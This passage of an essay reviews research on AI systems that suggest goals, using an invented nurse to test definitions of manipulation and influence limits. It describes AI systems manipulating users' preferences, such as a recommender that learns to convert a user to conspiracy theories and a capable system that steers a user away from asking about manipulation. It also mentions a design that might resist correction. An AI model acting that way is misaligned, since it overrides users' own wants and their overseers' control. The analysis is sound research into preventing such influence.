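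Disappointment is no more reliable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. His dislike doesn't prove that the assistant was wrong to help, since he had wanted to be a poet more than to be happy.

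### Rewards that a system can change

Designers usually train an AI system on a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, the system's actions can change θ, so the person can value the same event differently before and after the change.

In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he values the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. Suppose the system maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, and doing nothing is worth 0. Over n steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time is worth

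−100 + 100(n − 1)

which is positive whenever n is greater than 2. The system therefore converts him, although he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have an objective close to this one, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences seems safer if he starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories, because the system won't show him any. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot with the same objective might encourage a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because he approved of them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

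Ana's March weights favour the course. If joining the walking group would lead her to drop the course, a suggester that kept to those weights would have a reason to hide the group from her.

The mathematics doesn't determine whether the system should follow Bob's earlier or later preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Bob is afraid of water, hates his first swimming lesson and loves every later one. Most people would want the system to book the lessons.

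Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One cautious rule allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing, whichever reward function the person might come to have. As Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment*, doing nothing always passes, so this rule would probably recommend it often. Mentioning the walking group to Ana would fail the rule if she would otherwise have taken the course, because the course scores higher under her March weights.

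### Comparing Ana with the person she would have been

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of possible future AI systems that resemble the human brain. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for a principled line between manipulating people and changing their goals in a good way, which he calls "counsel". He reviews the definitions he can find and rejects each one for his purposes.

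Max Harms proposed a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). The system loses points for any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. He didn't know how to separate the changes people welcome on reflection from the ones they don't.

By this standard, the walking group was a bad suggestion, because Ana's weight on recognition is 0.1 and would have been 0.3 if the suggester had stayed silent. This is true even though the suggester only told her when and where the group met, and the walks themselves changed the weight.

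Byrnes objected that the stopgap is worse than Harms thought, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only a person's basic values, not the plans that serve them. Under his rule, a system could tell him that a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him intense stories about pigs' suffering that change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes then added a note saying that he might have overstated his objection, though he still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the systems he works on.

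Harms's distinction helps with facts, but it is hard to apply to Ana. If she valued recognition for its own sake, the walking group changed her values. But perhaps she wanted it only because she felt useless at work, and leading patients around a park has made her feel useful. Then she has only found a better way to get something she wanted all along. Her record, which gives recognition a weight of 0.3, doesn't show which is true. The suggester could have asked her in March, "If you felt useful, would you still want people to notice?"

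If the suggester had said nothing, other people would still have influenced Ana. She might have spent the summer hearing her ward manager talk about promotion, and her weight on recognition might have risen to 0.5. Harms's comparison would then treat the ward manager's influence as part of the correct starting point. Harms would even let a system tell the story about the pigs if it needed to counteract some other pressure and keep the person's wants close to what they would have been had the system done nothing.

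### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

Another possible baseline is what Ana would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. A suggester gives counsel when it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her when it moves her away. Suggesting the walking group would count as counsel if an ideally reflective Ana would also care less about recognition.

Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result. A person might go mad given infinite time, and many people might not reach true beliefs even under ideal conditions. A system that followed this standard might also resist correction, because it would serve the person's eventual conclusions instead of her present instructions. If Ana told the suggester to stop mentioning walking, it could reply that she would eventually change her mind.

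Ana's conclusion might also depend on where she started. If she began reflecting after a summer on the hills, she might decide that recognition was vanity, but after a winter of training three new nurses without being thanked, she might decide that it was a matter of fairness. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that people are bundles of contradictory desires that don't lead to any single coherent conclusion.

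Another commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal from the research group ARC Theory that needs no ideal thinker. The system considers the person's future selves after each action it could take, and acts only if they approve on the whole. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The selves who saw it would be delighted, but the many who didn't would be horrified, so the system wouldn't show it.

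This at least stops a suggestion from being judged only by the person it produced. In the table of Ana's possible Septembers, two of the three Anas prefer the course to the walking group. But suppose the suggester could also have proposed two other outdoor clubs that would have changed her in the same way as the walking group. Three of the five Anas would then prefer the walking group. The result depends on how the suggester divides up the options, and the commenter acknowledged that choosing which selves to count and how much weight to give each is a serious difficulty.

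A designer can apply a rough version of the idea by asking current members, people who left the walking group, and people who chose the course whether the group was worthwhile. Their answers would be about their own lives, though, and may not apply to Ana.

### Having no stake in what she ends up wanting

The suggester could also give Ana information without trying to change her desires in any particular way. Her desires might still change, but nobody would have chosen the information for that purpose. Byrnes thinks this fits common intuitions well.

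He rejects it because he wants very capable systems to explain new and difficult ideas, especially about AI safety. He argues that a system can't do this well unless it cares whether the listener understands, notices where she is confused, and looks for a better explanation. Since beliefs and desires are closely connected, a system that works to change her beliefs is also working on what she will want.

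A commenter suggested that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any conclusion. That might not be enough for Byrnes's purposes, but it suits a goal suggester. The designer could check whether Ana can state the hours, the cost and the main drawback of the course, and give the suggester no credit for whether she signs up. Many firms will find this hard to accept, because they earn money from sign-ups.

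By this standard, the walking group was a good suggestion if the suggester chose it because it scored well on Ana's March weights, but manipulation if it did so because a less ambitious Ana would be easier to please. Ana could see the same words on her screen in both cases. A designer with access to the program could test for the difference by changing only its forecast of her later wants and checking whether it still proposed the group.

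Another commenter proposed checking whether the outcome depends on who is listening. A system designed to make everyone choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person, but every conversation will end with pink ponies. Advice leads different people to different conclusions. This test is useful for comparing conversations with many users, although people can also reach the same conclusion because it is right.

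Neither check covers carelessness. A suggester might have no stake in what its users want and still propose goals that predictably leave many of them bored with their jobs. That would not be manipulation, but the designer should have warned them.

### Letting Ana judge

Byrnes notes that people tend to say "counsel" when an influence seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad. A system could learn to predict these judgements and avoid anything the person would object to. He adds that the person should judge in advance, since someone who has been brainwashed will be glad it happened.

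In March, the suggester could have told Ana that people who join walking groups sometimes lose interest in promotion, and asked how she would feel about that. If she said it would be a relief, then she wanted the change. If she said she would hate to stop caring about her standing at work, her contentment in September counts for much less. Quite likely she would have no idea, since few people have thought about which of their desires they would be willing to lose.

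Byrnes objects that a system can gradually change the judgement it relies on. Suppose the suggester asks Ana every month whether the next small change is acceptable. By July, she already cares less about recognition than she did in March, and her answers reflect that. She could approve every change and still reach a result she would have refused if she had seen the whole sequence at the start. Keeping her March answer and showing it to her in July would help only if she still takes it seriously.

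Two commenters disagreed about how well honesty protects a user from manipulation. One imagined a system that likes pink ponies and has to report anything the user might consider manipulative. It admits that it keeps describing futures full of ponies in attractive terms, and the user can tell it to stop. The commenter thought that if she lets it continue and ends up wanting ponies, she must actually like that future. The other replied that a capable system could steer her away from asking about manipulation, or arrange things so that the honest answer sounded harmless.

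### Whether a modest suggester needs a definition

Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no "True Name" (a precise definition that would hold up when a powerful system looked for ways around it), or at least none useful for AI safety. He traces the problem to ordinary ideas about free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, people say Bob caused the result because they trace it back to his will and no further. But every choice has earlier causes, including those people regard as their own. The better a system can predict how Ana will respond to each thing it might tell her, the less sense it makes to separate her decision from its own.

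Several commenters thought he gave up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will. In this account, one party gives another false or partial information, and the other acts on it with a result that serves the first party's preferences. That covers lying and misleading omissions, but not the walking group, where Ana believed nothing false. Another accepted that there is no sharp line and proposed that people judge case by case, which would give decent if imperfect results.

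Whether a rough rule against manipulation is good enough depends on what might exploit its gaps. Byrnes worries about a system with strong aims of its own, which could follow every such rule while slowly changing what people count as manipulation. He makes no claim about language models. Ana's suggester sends her a few ideas a month and has no plan for what kind of person she becomes. A rule such as "don't repeat a goal she has refused" has obvious gaps, but the suggester isn't searching for them.

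Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a system with a small, temporary effect may need only a simple model of its users, while a personalised one that stays with them for years needs stronger safeguards.

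This excuse can fail even for a suggester that isn't very intelligent. Training on clicks, sales or later satisfaction is a search for whatever raises those numbers, which may include changing the user's wants. Bob's system could learn to convert him by trial and error without representing him as a person. So a modest suggester can probably do without Byrnes's definition as long as its designer doesn't reward it for how users feel or behave afterwards. This doesn't cover a suggester that talks to Ana every day for ten years, which isn't modest even if each of its suggestions is.

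### Limiting how far and how fast wants move

Kanwal and Tran hold that no system can avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern how preferences change over time. They describe four layers of preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and values. Interacting with a system can change any of these, and even a question meant to measure a preference may help create it.

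They propose five constraints on how a system may pursue the person's well-being.

- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't set her layers of preference against one another, for example by encouraging extra work for her family's sake that leaves her no time with them.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she should still approve of the path she took.
- **Bounded influence.** It may shift her preferences only so far and so fast.
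- **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it isn't sure what she wants, it should keep her options open, perhaps by reminding Ana that she can postpone her place on the course instead of giving it up.

Approval at the end can't do much alone, because a brainwashed person would also approve. The constraint on influence has to catch such cases. Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing a person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

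Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

Here d is any suitable measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a limit δ. In this invented example, Ana's weights would have stayed at 0.3 and 0.3 without the suggester, and the distance is the sum of the changes in her weights.

| Month | Time outdoors | Recognition | Distance, Δ | Total so far |
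|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| May | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| June | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| July | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| August | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| September | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits Δ, which measures how far they are from the baseline. If the designer sets δ at 0.15, Ana passes the limit in May even though her preferences never move by more than 0.1 in a month. To limit speed, the designer would have to compare each month's distance with the previous month's.

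Ana stops changing in July, but the total counted against the budget keeps growing by 0.4 a month, so a budget of 2 runs out in October. Any lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed budget. The suggester could stay within the budget only by avoiding goals that change people permanently or by steering Ana back to her old wants, which would itself be an attempt to control what she wants.

Comparing averages can also hide influence. If a suggester is equally likely to turn Ana into the walker, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, or the careerist, with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, her expected weights are still 0.3 and 0.3. The formula then gives a distance of zero, even though either change is large.

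A designer could fix these faults, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas only as a sketch. The choice of baseline is harder to fix. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Ana, a good careers adviser seems a fairer comparison than silence, since it would allow as much influence as people already accept from an adviser. But somebody has to decide what a good adviser would have done. Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects discrimination or addiction, because it would preserve the harm.

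The framework's main benefit for a suggester may be that it makes the designer keep a history of each user's weights. If Ana's record shows only her current weights, nobody will notice that her weight on recognition fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the months after she followed a suggestion. With the history, she can say whether she is glad about the change, and the designer can see whether many users are changing in the same direction.

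### Where a suggester has least to go on

Some choices give a suggester much more to work with than others. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, distinguishes easy, hard and transformative choices.

In an easy choice, the person can in principle rank the options by how much she expects to value them. Ana's choice between the wound-care course and the leadership certificate is easy because the course serves each of her desires at least as well as the certificate does. A suggester can save her time and correct her estimates.

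In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a physician, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue truth. He calls such options "on a par", following the philosopher Ruth Chang. The existing reasons don't settle the choice, so the person can either drift into an option or commit to one by making some feature of it her reason for choosing it. Talking to a language model may help her find such a reason. Villiger thinks text from a model becomes her reason only if she recognises it as one and adopts it.

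This offers another reading of Ana's summer. If the course and the walking group were on a par for her, she may have decided in April to be someone who spends her free time outdoors, and given recognition less weight as a result. The suggester would then have given her an occasion to commit, and the change would be largely her own doing, though her weights in September would be the same on either reading.

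Villiger warns that someone who commits to tennis will choose it over football every time, just as if she had always preferred it, so a system that learns from her choices will treat an open question as settled. He suggests programming systems to flag a possible hard choice when the options serve different kinds of value, neither is better in every respect, and the evidence fits several explanations. For Ana, that would mean showing the course and the group side by side without the scores of 0.52 and 0.36, which imply that the suggester knows how to weigh recognition against fresh air for her.

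A suggester has the least information when the choice is transformative, such as whether to become a parent for the first time. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person can't know what parenthood is like for her until she experiences it, and that the experience may also change what she values. Villiger considers several ways an AI system might supply the missing information and finds that none of them works.

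- **Other people's ratings.** Utility has no natural zero or unit, so another parent's score of 80 means nothing to her until she can match two points on that parent's scale with two on her own. Thermometers have the freezing and boiling points of water for this purpose, but nobody has found the equivalent for how much people value their lives.
- **Her own data.** A system could count how many baby videos she watches, but it would still need a general rule linking baby videos to enjoying parenthood. If the rule comes from other people, the prediction describes people like her. If it comes from her past choices, it concerns things other than parenthood.
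- **A simulated future self.** She could talk to a language model trained to imitate her as a parent, but the model has never had a child. Villiger sees no reason to think it would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle how much weight she should give her current preferences relative to the ones she would have as a parent. Reports from existing parents raise the same difficulty as Ana's contentment in September, because parenthood has changed the people giving them.

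Villiger may be too strict about how such information can be used. If many people in similar circumstances lost their health or their homes after making a certain choice, that would be a good reason for caution, even though nobody could calculate the value of the choice for one person. A suggester can report those facts, help the person find others who chose each way, and look for a way for her to try part of the experience, but it shouldn't attach a score to the choice. Ana could try the walking group for one Saturday and never go back, so even a poor prediction would have done her little harm, whereas first-time parenthood can't be tried out in a comparable way.

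### Design choices and what they cost

**Limits on repetition.** People tend to like things more after seeing them several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Villiger cites Sharadin's argument that a recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing its users, recommending the same kind of film until they like it. A suggester could offer a goal twice and then drop it unless something relevant changes, such as the price of the course. It should count rewordings too, because showing an unwilling user seven different outdoor goals is much like showing them one goal seven times. However, people sometimes need to hear a good idea more than twice. Ana might have joined the walking group after the third mention and been grateful.

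**Stated reasons.** The suggester can tell Ana which of her desires a goal would serve, why she might reject it and how it might change what she wants. She can then check each reason and accept or reject it. But reasons also persuade, and a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a system can steer someone by choosing which truths to tell, even if it only makes her beliefs more accurate. Requiring the suggester to give a reason against each goal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the suggester can choose a weak one. The suggester will also often be guessing how a goal might change her, and a confident guess may help cause the change.

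**Rival options.** A suggester can pair each goal with another that would probably change Ana's wants in a different way, such as the course with the walking group. Ana then chooses between two changes and is less likely to change without noticing. This takes more of her time, and a weak rival would make the favoured goal look better than it is. To prevent that, the designer could require the rival to rank first under some plausible set of weights. The course and the group would both qualify, but Ana may find it harder to choose between two strong options that are on a par than to decide on a single suggestion.

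**Prior consent to kinds of influence.** Another commenter on Byrnes's post thought that a system need only be honest when it improves someone's predictions, but should ask before changing their preferences. For example, the commenter would probably let a system make salads more enjoyable to them than burgers, but would want to be asked first. Ana could say in March which kinds of influence she permits.

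| Kind of influence | Ana's answer | What the answer may cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about pay, hours and places | Always | The suggester can still steer her by choosing which facts to give |
| Arguments for caring more or less about something | Only when she asks | She may never hear an argument that she would have found convincing |
| Moving stories about people who pursued the goal | Never | A story might be the best way for her to imagine an unfamiliar life |
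| Reminders about goals she has adopted | Once a week | A week may be too long when she is close to giving up |

When Ana consents in advance, she predicts that she will be glad of the influence, and she may be wrong. In the same discussion, someone noted that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach. Ana's permission to use arguments therefore shouldn't excuse every way the suggester might use them.

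Ana may also change her mind about the permissions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. This is the Anchoring Problem that Lang describes. A suggester could let Ana withdraw a permission immediately but wait a week before acting on a new one, so that it can't talk her into allowing more influence and use it in the same conversation. But if Ana asks for moving stories the evening before she has to accept or decline a place on the course, she will have to decide without them.

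## Presenting suggestions and measuring whether they help

Suppose the suggester has settled on the walking group and the wound-care course for Ana. It could give her two finished goals to accept, or describe the options and let her write the goals herself. Even if the content is the same, she may be much less likely to act on a goal that something else wrote for her.

### When a model writes the goals

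*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) compared goals that people wrote for themselves with goals that a language model wrote for them. The participants were 470 US adults who hadn't yet made a New Year's resolution, and each wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Some, chosen at random, then read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. The others retyped, word for word, three SMART goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written based on what they said about their year.

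| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Retyped the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| How well the goals met the SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| The goal reflects what I truly want (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| I feel capable of achieving it in time (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| It would be extremely challenging (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
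| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

Participants rated psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own, through statements such as "I feel like these are *my* goals". Another language model scored the goals against the SMART criteria, and human raters who checked 90 of them found a similar gap.

The last row covers the 332 people who returned after two weeks. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 36 by the usual formula. People who had written their own goals also remembered them better, although the model's goals contained more numbers and dates. Chi and colleagues had expected people to feel at least as confident of achieving the model's goals, because clear goals usually seem more attainable. Instead, people felt less capable of achieving the model's goals, even though they rated them less difficult.

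### What ownership explains

To find out why, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They multiplied the effect of the model's authorship on ownership by the relationship between ownership and each outcome among people in the same group. Ownership accounted for 84–108% of the effects on commitment and the other ratings. A share above 100% means that the effect remaining after allowing for ownership is in the opposite direction. The SMART scores explained none of the differences in commitment, confidence or how much people wanted the goals.

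Ownership accounted for much less of the effect on what people did, at 32%, and the interval around that estimate only just excludes zero.

Even these shares may overstate the effect of ownership, because the experiment didn't assign it at random. A goal that doesn't suit someone will probably feel less like her own, attract less commitment and lead to less action, whoever wrote it. GPT-5.2 chose the subject of each goal as well as the wording. If Ana wrote about a tiring winter and mentioned the ridge path once, the model might set her a goal about sleep, and she might reject it because she wanted to go walking. Chi and colleagues interpret their results as a drawback of AI authorship, but the experiment can't show whether the wording or the choice of subject was responsible. Adding a third group, whose members chose their own subjects and had the model write the goals, would help to distinguish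 the two.

Participants also couldn't edit the model's goals, reject them or choose among alternatives. The model received only the reflection, with no separate list of values, and couldn't ask questions. The study therefore tests what happens when people leave the writing of their goals entirely to a model, not when a suggester offers Ana several candidates and lets her change them. Participants reported their own actions, and one small step counted as action.

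The loss of ownership was greater among people with low self-efficacy, meaning little general confidence that they can do what they set out to do. By reducing ownership, having the model write the goal lowered commitment by an estimated 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above. Chi and colleagues point out that people with low self-efficacy may also be the most likely to ask AI for help. They base this on earlier research, since their own participants didn't choose which group to join. If they are right, writing a goal for a hesitant user is the wrong way to help her. They recommend giving her more prompts, examples and choices while she writes it herself.

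Two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually become committed to goals that a model wrote. Commitment fell by 0.41 points among people who had written their own goals and by only 0.05 among those with model-written goals. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to a floor effect, meaning that commitment was already too low to drop much further. But it averaged about 4.5 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen much further. The gap between the two groups might have kept narrowing over several months.

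### Helping with goals people choose themselves

A model can also help people with goals they choose themselves. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had 543 people in the UK each choose a goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python. One of five chatbots then helped each person make the goal more specific and plan when and where to act on it.

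The simplest chatbot explained the principles in two fixed messages. With guidance, the chatbot took people through the steps one at a time. With suggestions, GPT-4o added three examples at each step, based on what the person had said. With feedback, it pointed out what was missing, such as a date, and waited for the person to supply it.

| Chatbot | Specificity of goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
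|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed messages | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Feedback improved both the goals and the plans, while adding suggestions to guidance had no further benefit. But these suggestions only showed people how to word or carry out a goal they had already chosen. Someone who had chosen to run a marathon saw examples of marathon goals. The result is therefore weak evidence against suggesting a goal the person hasn't thought of.

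People who used the chatbot with all three features had weaker intentions to act than those who saw only the fixed messages. Their commitment was lower too, though that difference could easily be chance. The study had no follow-up, so it can't show whether they actually did less. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have made people feel less in control, or that people realized how much effort the goal would take when they worked out the details.

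If the details put people off, that may be a good result. Suppose Ana loses interest in the wound-care course when she learns that it takes eight hours a week. The suggester has saved her from starting something she would have dropped by November. A designer who measured success by how many people commit would have a reason to hide the hours from her.

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals with no help, after a written questionnaire, or with a chatbot coach called Leon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The questionnaire and Leon covered similar topics, including what gave people energy and what mattered to them. Two weeks later, among the 323 people in the final analysis, average progress on a 7-point scale was 3.02 with no help, 3.34 with the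 questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon.

Leon did significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than the questionnaire. The comparison with the questionnaire may slightly understate Leon's advantage, because the people who stayed in the questionnaire group may have been unusually persistent. That group had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, and it accounted for 53 of the 84 people who quit during the first session.

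People who talked to Leon felt more accountable for their goals, and the mediation analysis linked this feeling to slightly more progress than people made with the questionnaire. But Ana could feel just as accountable for finishing the certificate that the firm sells as for finishing the wound-care course. Her progress would show that the check-ins worked, but not that the suggester had proposed a good goal.

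### Plans that people can keep changing

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested help that continues after someone has set a goal, in this case to exercise more. A chatbot called Beebo helps users plan each week. It asks about their motives, past experience and likely obstacles, then proposes a plan, asks for comments and waits for them to confirm it. Users can change the plan themselves or ask Beebo to do it, and they review the results with Beebo every week.

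For four weeks, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version with no language model, in which they made plans from a menu. Apple Watches recorded their activity. Across both groups, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than before, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. The full app had no clear advantage, though the trial was too small to detect a modest one. The trial also had no group without an app, and participants received at least $126, so some of the increase may have come from taking part in a paid study.

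Plans made with Beebo were more varied, with an average of 3.8 types of activity compared with 2.5, and people completed slightly more of what they had planned. Their belief that exercise was doing them good rose by 1.2 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the other group. Jörke and colleagues didn't test whether differences like this one could be due to chance.

In interviews, people valued being able to move or replace a session instead of missing it. One person worked out with Beebo that she could walk around a shopping mall when it rained. But another said Beebo "kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Ana could have the same problem if her suggester offered an easier goal after every bad week.

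The survey asked how much people had shared in decisions about their plans, and those ratings rose slightly with Beebo and fell slightly without it. *Bloom* suggests that people like plans they can change. But the survey didn't measure psychological ownership, so it can't show whether editing a model's proposal restores the ownership that participants lost in the experiment by Chi and colleagues.

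### Measuring whether a goal fits

Feeling that a goal is your own doesn't show whether it suits you. People tend to value furniture more when they assemble it themselves, however well it turns out, and Chi and colleagues cite this "IKEA effect" to explain why people become attached to goals they write. A firm could use the same effect to sell certificates. If Ana typed three reasons for wanting the certificate and picked her own start date, getting it might soon feel like her own idea.

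Self-concordance comes closer to measuring fit. The psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot described it in 1999 as the degree to which a goal expresses a person's lasting interests and values. People can feel that a highly self-concordant goal was imposed on them because of how someone presented it, and they can feel ownership of a goal they wrote themselves that has little to do with their values.

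Schimpf and colleagues measured self-concordance in the career-goal trial by having people rate four kinds of reason for each goal from 1 to 5. Intrinsic reasons concern interest or enjoyment, and identified reasons concern what the person believes is important. Introjected reasons come from guilt or shame, and external reasons come from other people's demands or rewards. The score is

(intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

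and runs from −8 to +8. These are invented ratings for Ana.

| Goal | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking group | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +7 |
| Wound-care course | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Leadership certificate | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −3 |

Ana's low score for the certificate could alert the designer to a problem that her acceptance would hide. If she would feel guilty about not leading, the suggester may have persuaded her that an experienced nurse ought to lead.

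The self-concordance score has drawbacks for a suggester, though. The course loses points because Ana expects it to raise her pay, even though higher pay is one of her own desires. The score also doesn't check her limits. If she loved the night-shift team-lead post and believed that it mattered, the post would score well even though it would leave her with two dinners at home. The score can therefore supplement the consistency tests but not replace them.

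In the career-goal trial, neither Leon nor the questionnaire increased self-concordance, and people with higher self-concordance scores made no more progress than those with lower scores. Everyone had chosen their own goals, which may have left little room for improvement. Schimpf and colleagues also suggest that self-concordance may matter more over months than in the first two weeks.

Leon's job was to help with careers, but it was instructed to follow the user's lead when something else mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, about 40% of the goals people set with Leon had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13% of those set with no help and 11% of those set after the questionnaire. The analysis also found that, among Leon's users, people with at least one such goal had higher self-concordance. They weren't randomly assigned to set these goals, so the goals may not have caused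 the difference. Still, if a suggester offers Ana only career goals, her preference for being outdoors might never come up.

### Why approval can mislead

Many firms will probably rely on asking people whether they like their suggestions, because it is inexpensive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant, found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, broadly meaning a greater risk of weakening their own judgement. The reason may be that people like confident answers that agree with them, not that they enjoy losing control. Either way, a designer who chose between two versions of a suggester by their ratings could pick the more disempowering one.

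The career-goal trial shows a milder form of the problem. Right after the first session, people were more willing to recommend Leon than the questionnaire. Two weeks later, that difference was no longer significant, and progress didn't differ significantly either.

Time spent in an app can mislead in the same way. People with the full version of Bloom spent 5.6 times as long in it as the other group, with no clear gain in activity. Some also grew fond of the chatbot, and one credited her extra steps to "my little Beebo". Jörke and colleagues warn that features that make a chatbot seem human can help people keep going but may also encourage attachment and over-reliance.

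Designers can test for some of these risks before anyone uses the suggester. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape her future through her own actions. It has 500 simulated requests for each of six kinds of behaviour, four of which bear directly on goal suggestion. OpenAI's o3 model marks each answer out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

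| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What costs the assistant points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | Guessing instead of asking |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of an ordinary benefit, such as money | Steering the user towards the ordinary benefit |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | Making the decision |
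| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Agreeing to it |

Across 20 models, support for agency was low to moderate. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one that consistently asked clarifying questions. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a good average can hide the fault that matters most to a particular user. These results may not apply to the many newer models released since.

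The value test is close to Ana's case, since many people would think her rule against all borrowing is too strict. A suggester shouldn't try to talk her out of it, but it might reasonably ask whether the rule covers emergencies, and a marker could mistake that question for pressure. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about which responses support agency. The test also uses single simulated requests, so it can't measure what happens to someone who follows a suggester's advice for a year.

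### Showing Ana her options

Chi and colleagues recommend that the user write a first draft and the model suggest improvements. This works if Ana already has a goal in mind. If she doesn't, the suggester could describe an opportunity without writing a goal for her, as in this invented message.

> A Saturday walking group for cardiac patients needs a volunteer to help lead it for about four hours a week. You'd get more time outdoors and keep all your weekday dinners at home, but it wouldn't raise your income, and you'd spend part of your weekend with patients. I don't know whether the group meets in winter. Would you want to do this, or some changed version of it? You can also turn it down.

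Ana might write, "Help lead the group twice a month until September, then decide whether to continue." She has halved the commitment and added a date to reconsider it, neither of which the suggester proposed. The suggester can then give feedback on her version, for example that the group may need someone every week.

This approach is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is indirect. Chi and colleagues cite research on AI-assisted writing in which people felt more ownership of a text when they had written longer prompts for it. Nobody has shown this for goals, and some people will find a finished goal more convenient. The suggester could offer to write one if Ana asks, and check a few days later whether it still feels like hers.

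The suggester should also show the options in random order, so that Ana doesn't choose a goal just because it came first. It should always include the option to adopt none of them. Four or five options are probably enough, since Ana has to read the reasons for and against each.

### A trial of three approaches

A trial could test whether this kind of presentation helps. Everyone would first answer the same questions about their desires, values and free time, because answering them may help by itself. The suggester would generate four candidate goals for each person, and a program would then assign people to groups at random.

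| Group | What the person sees | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
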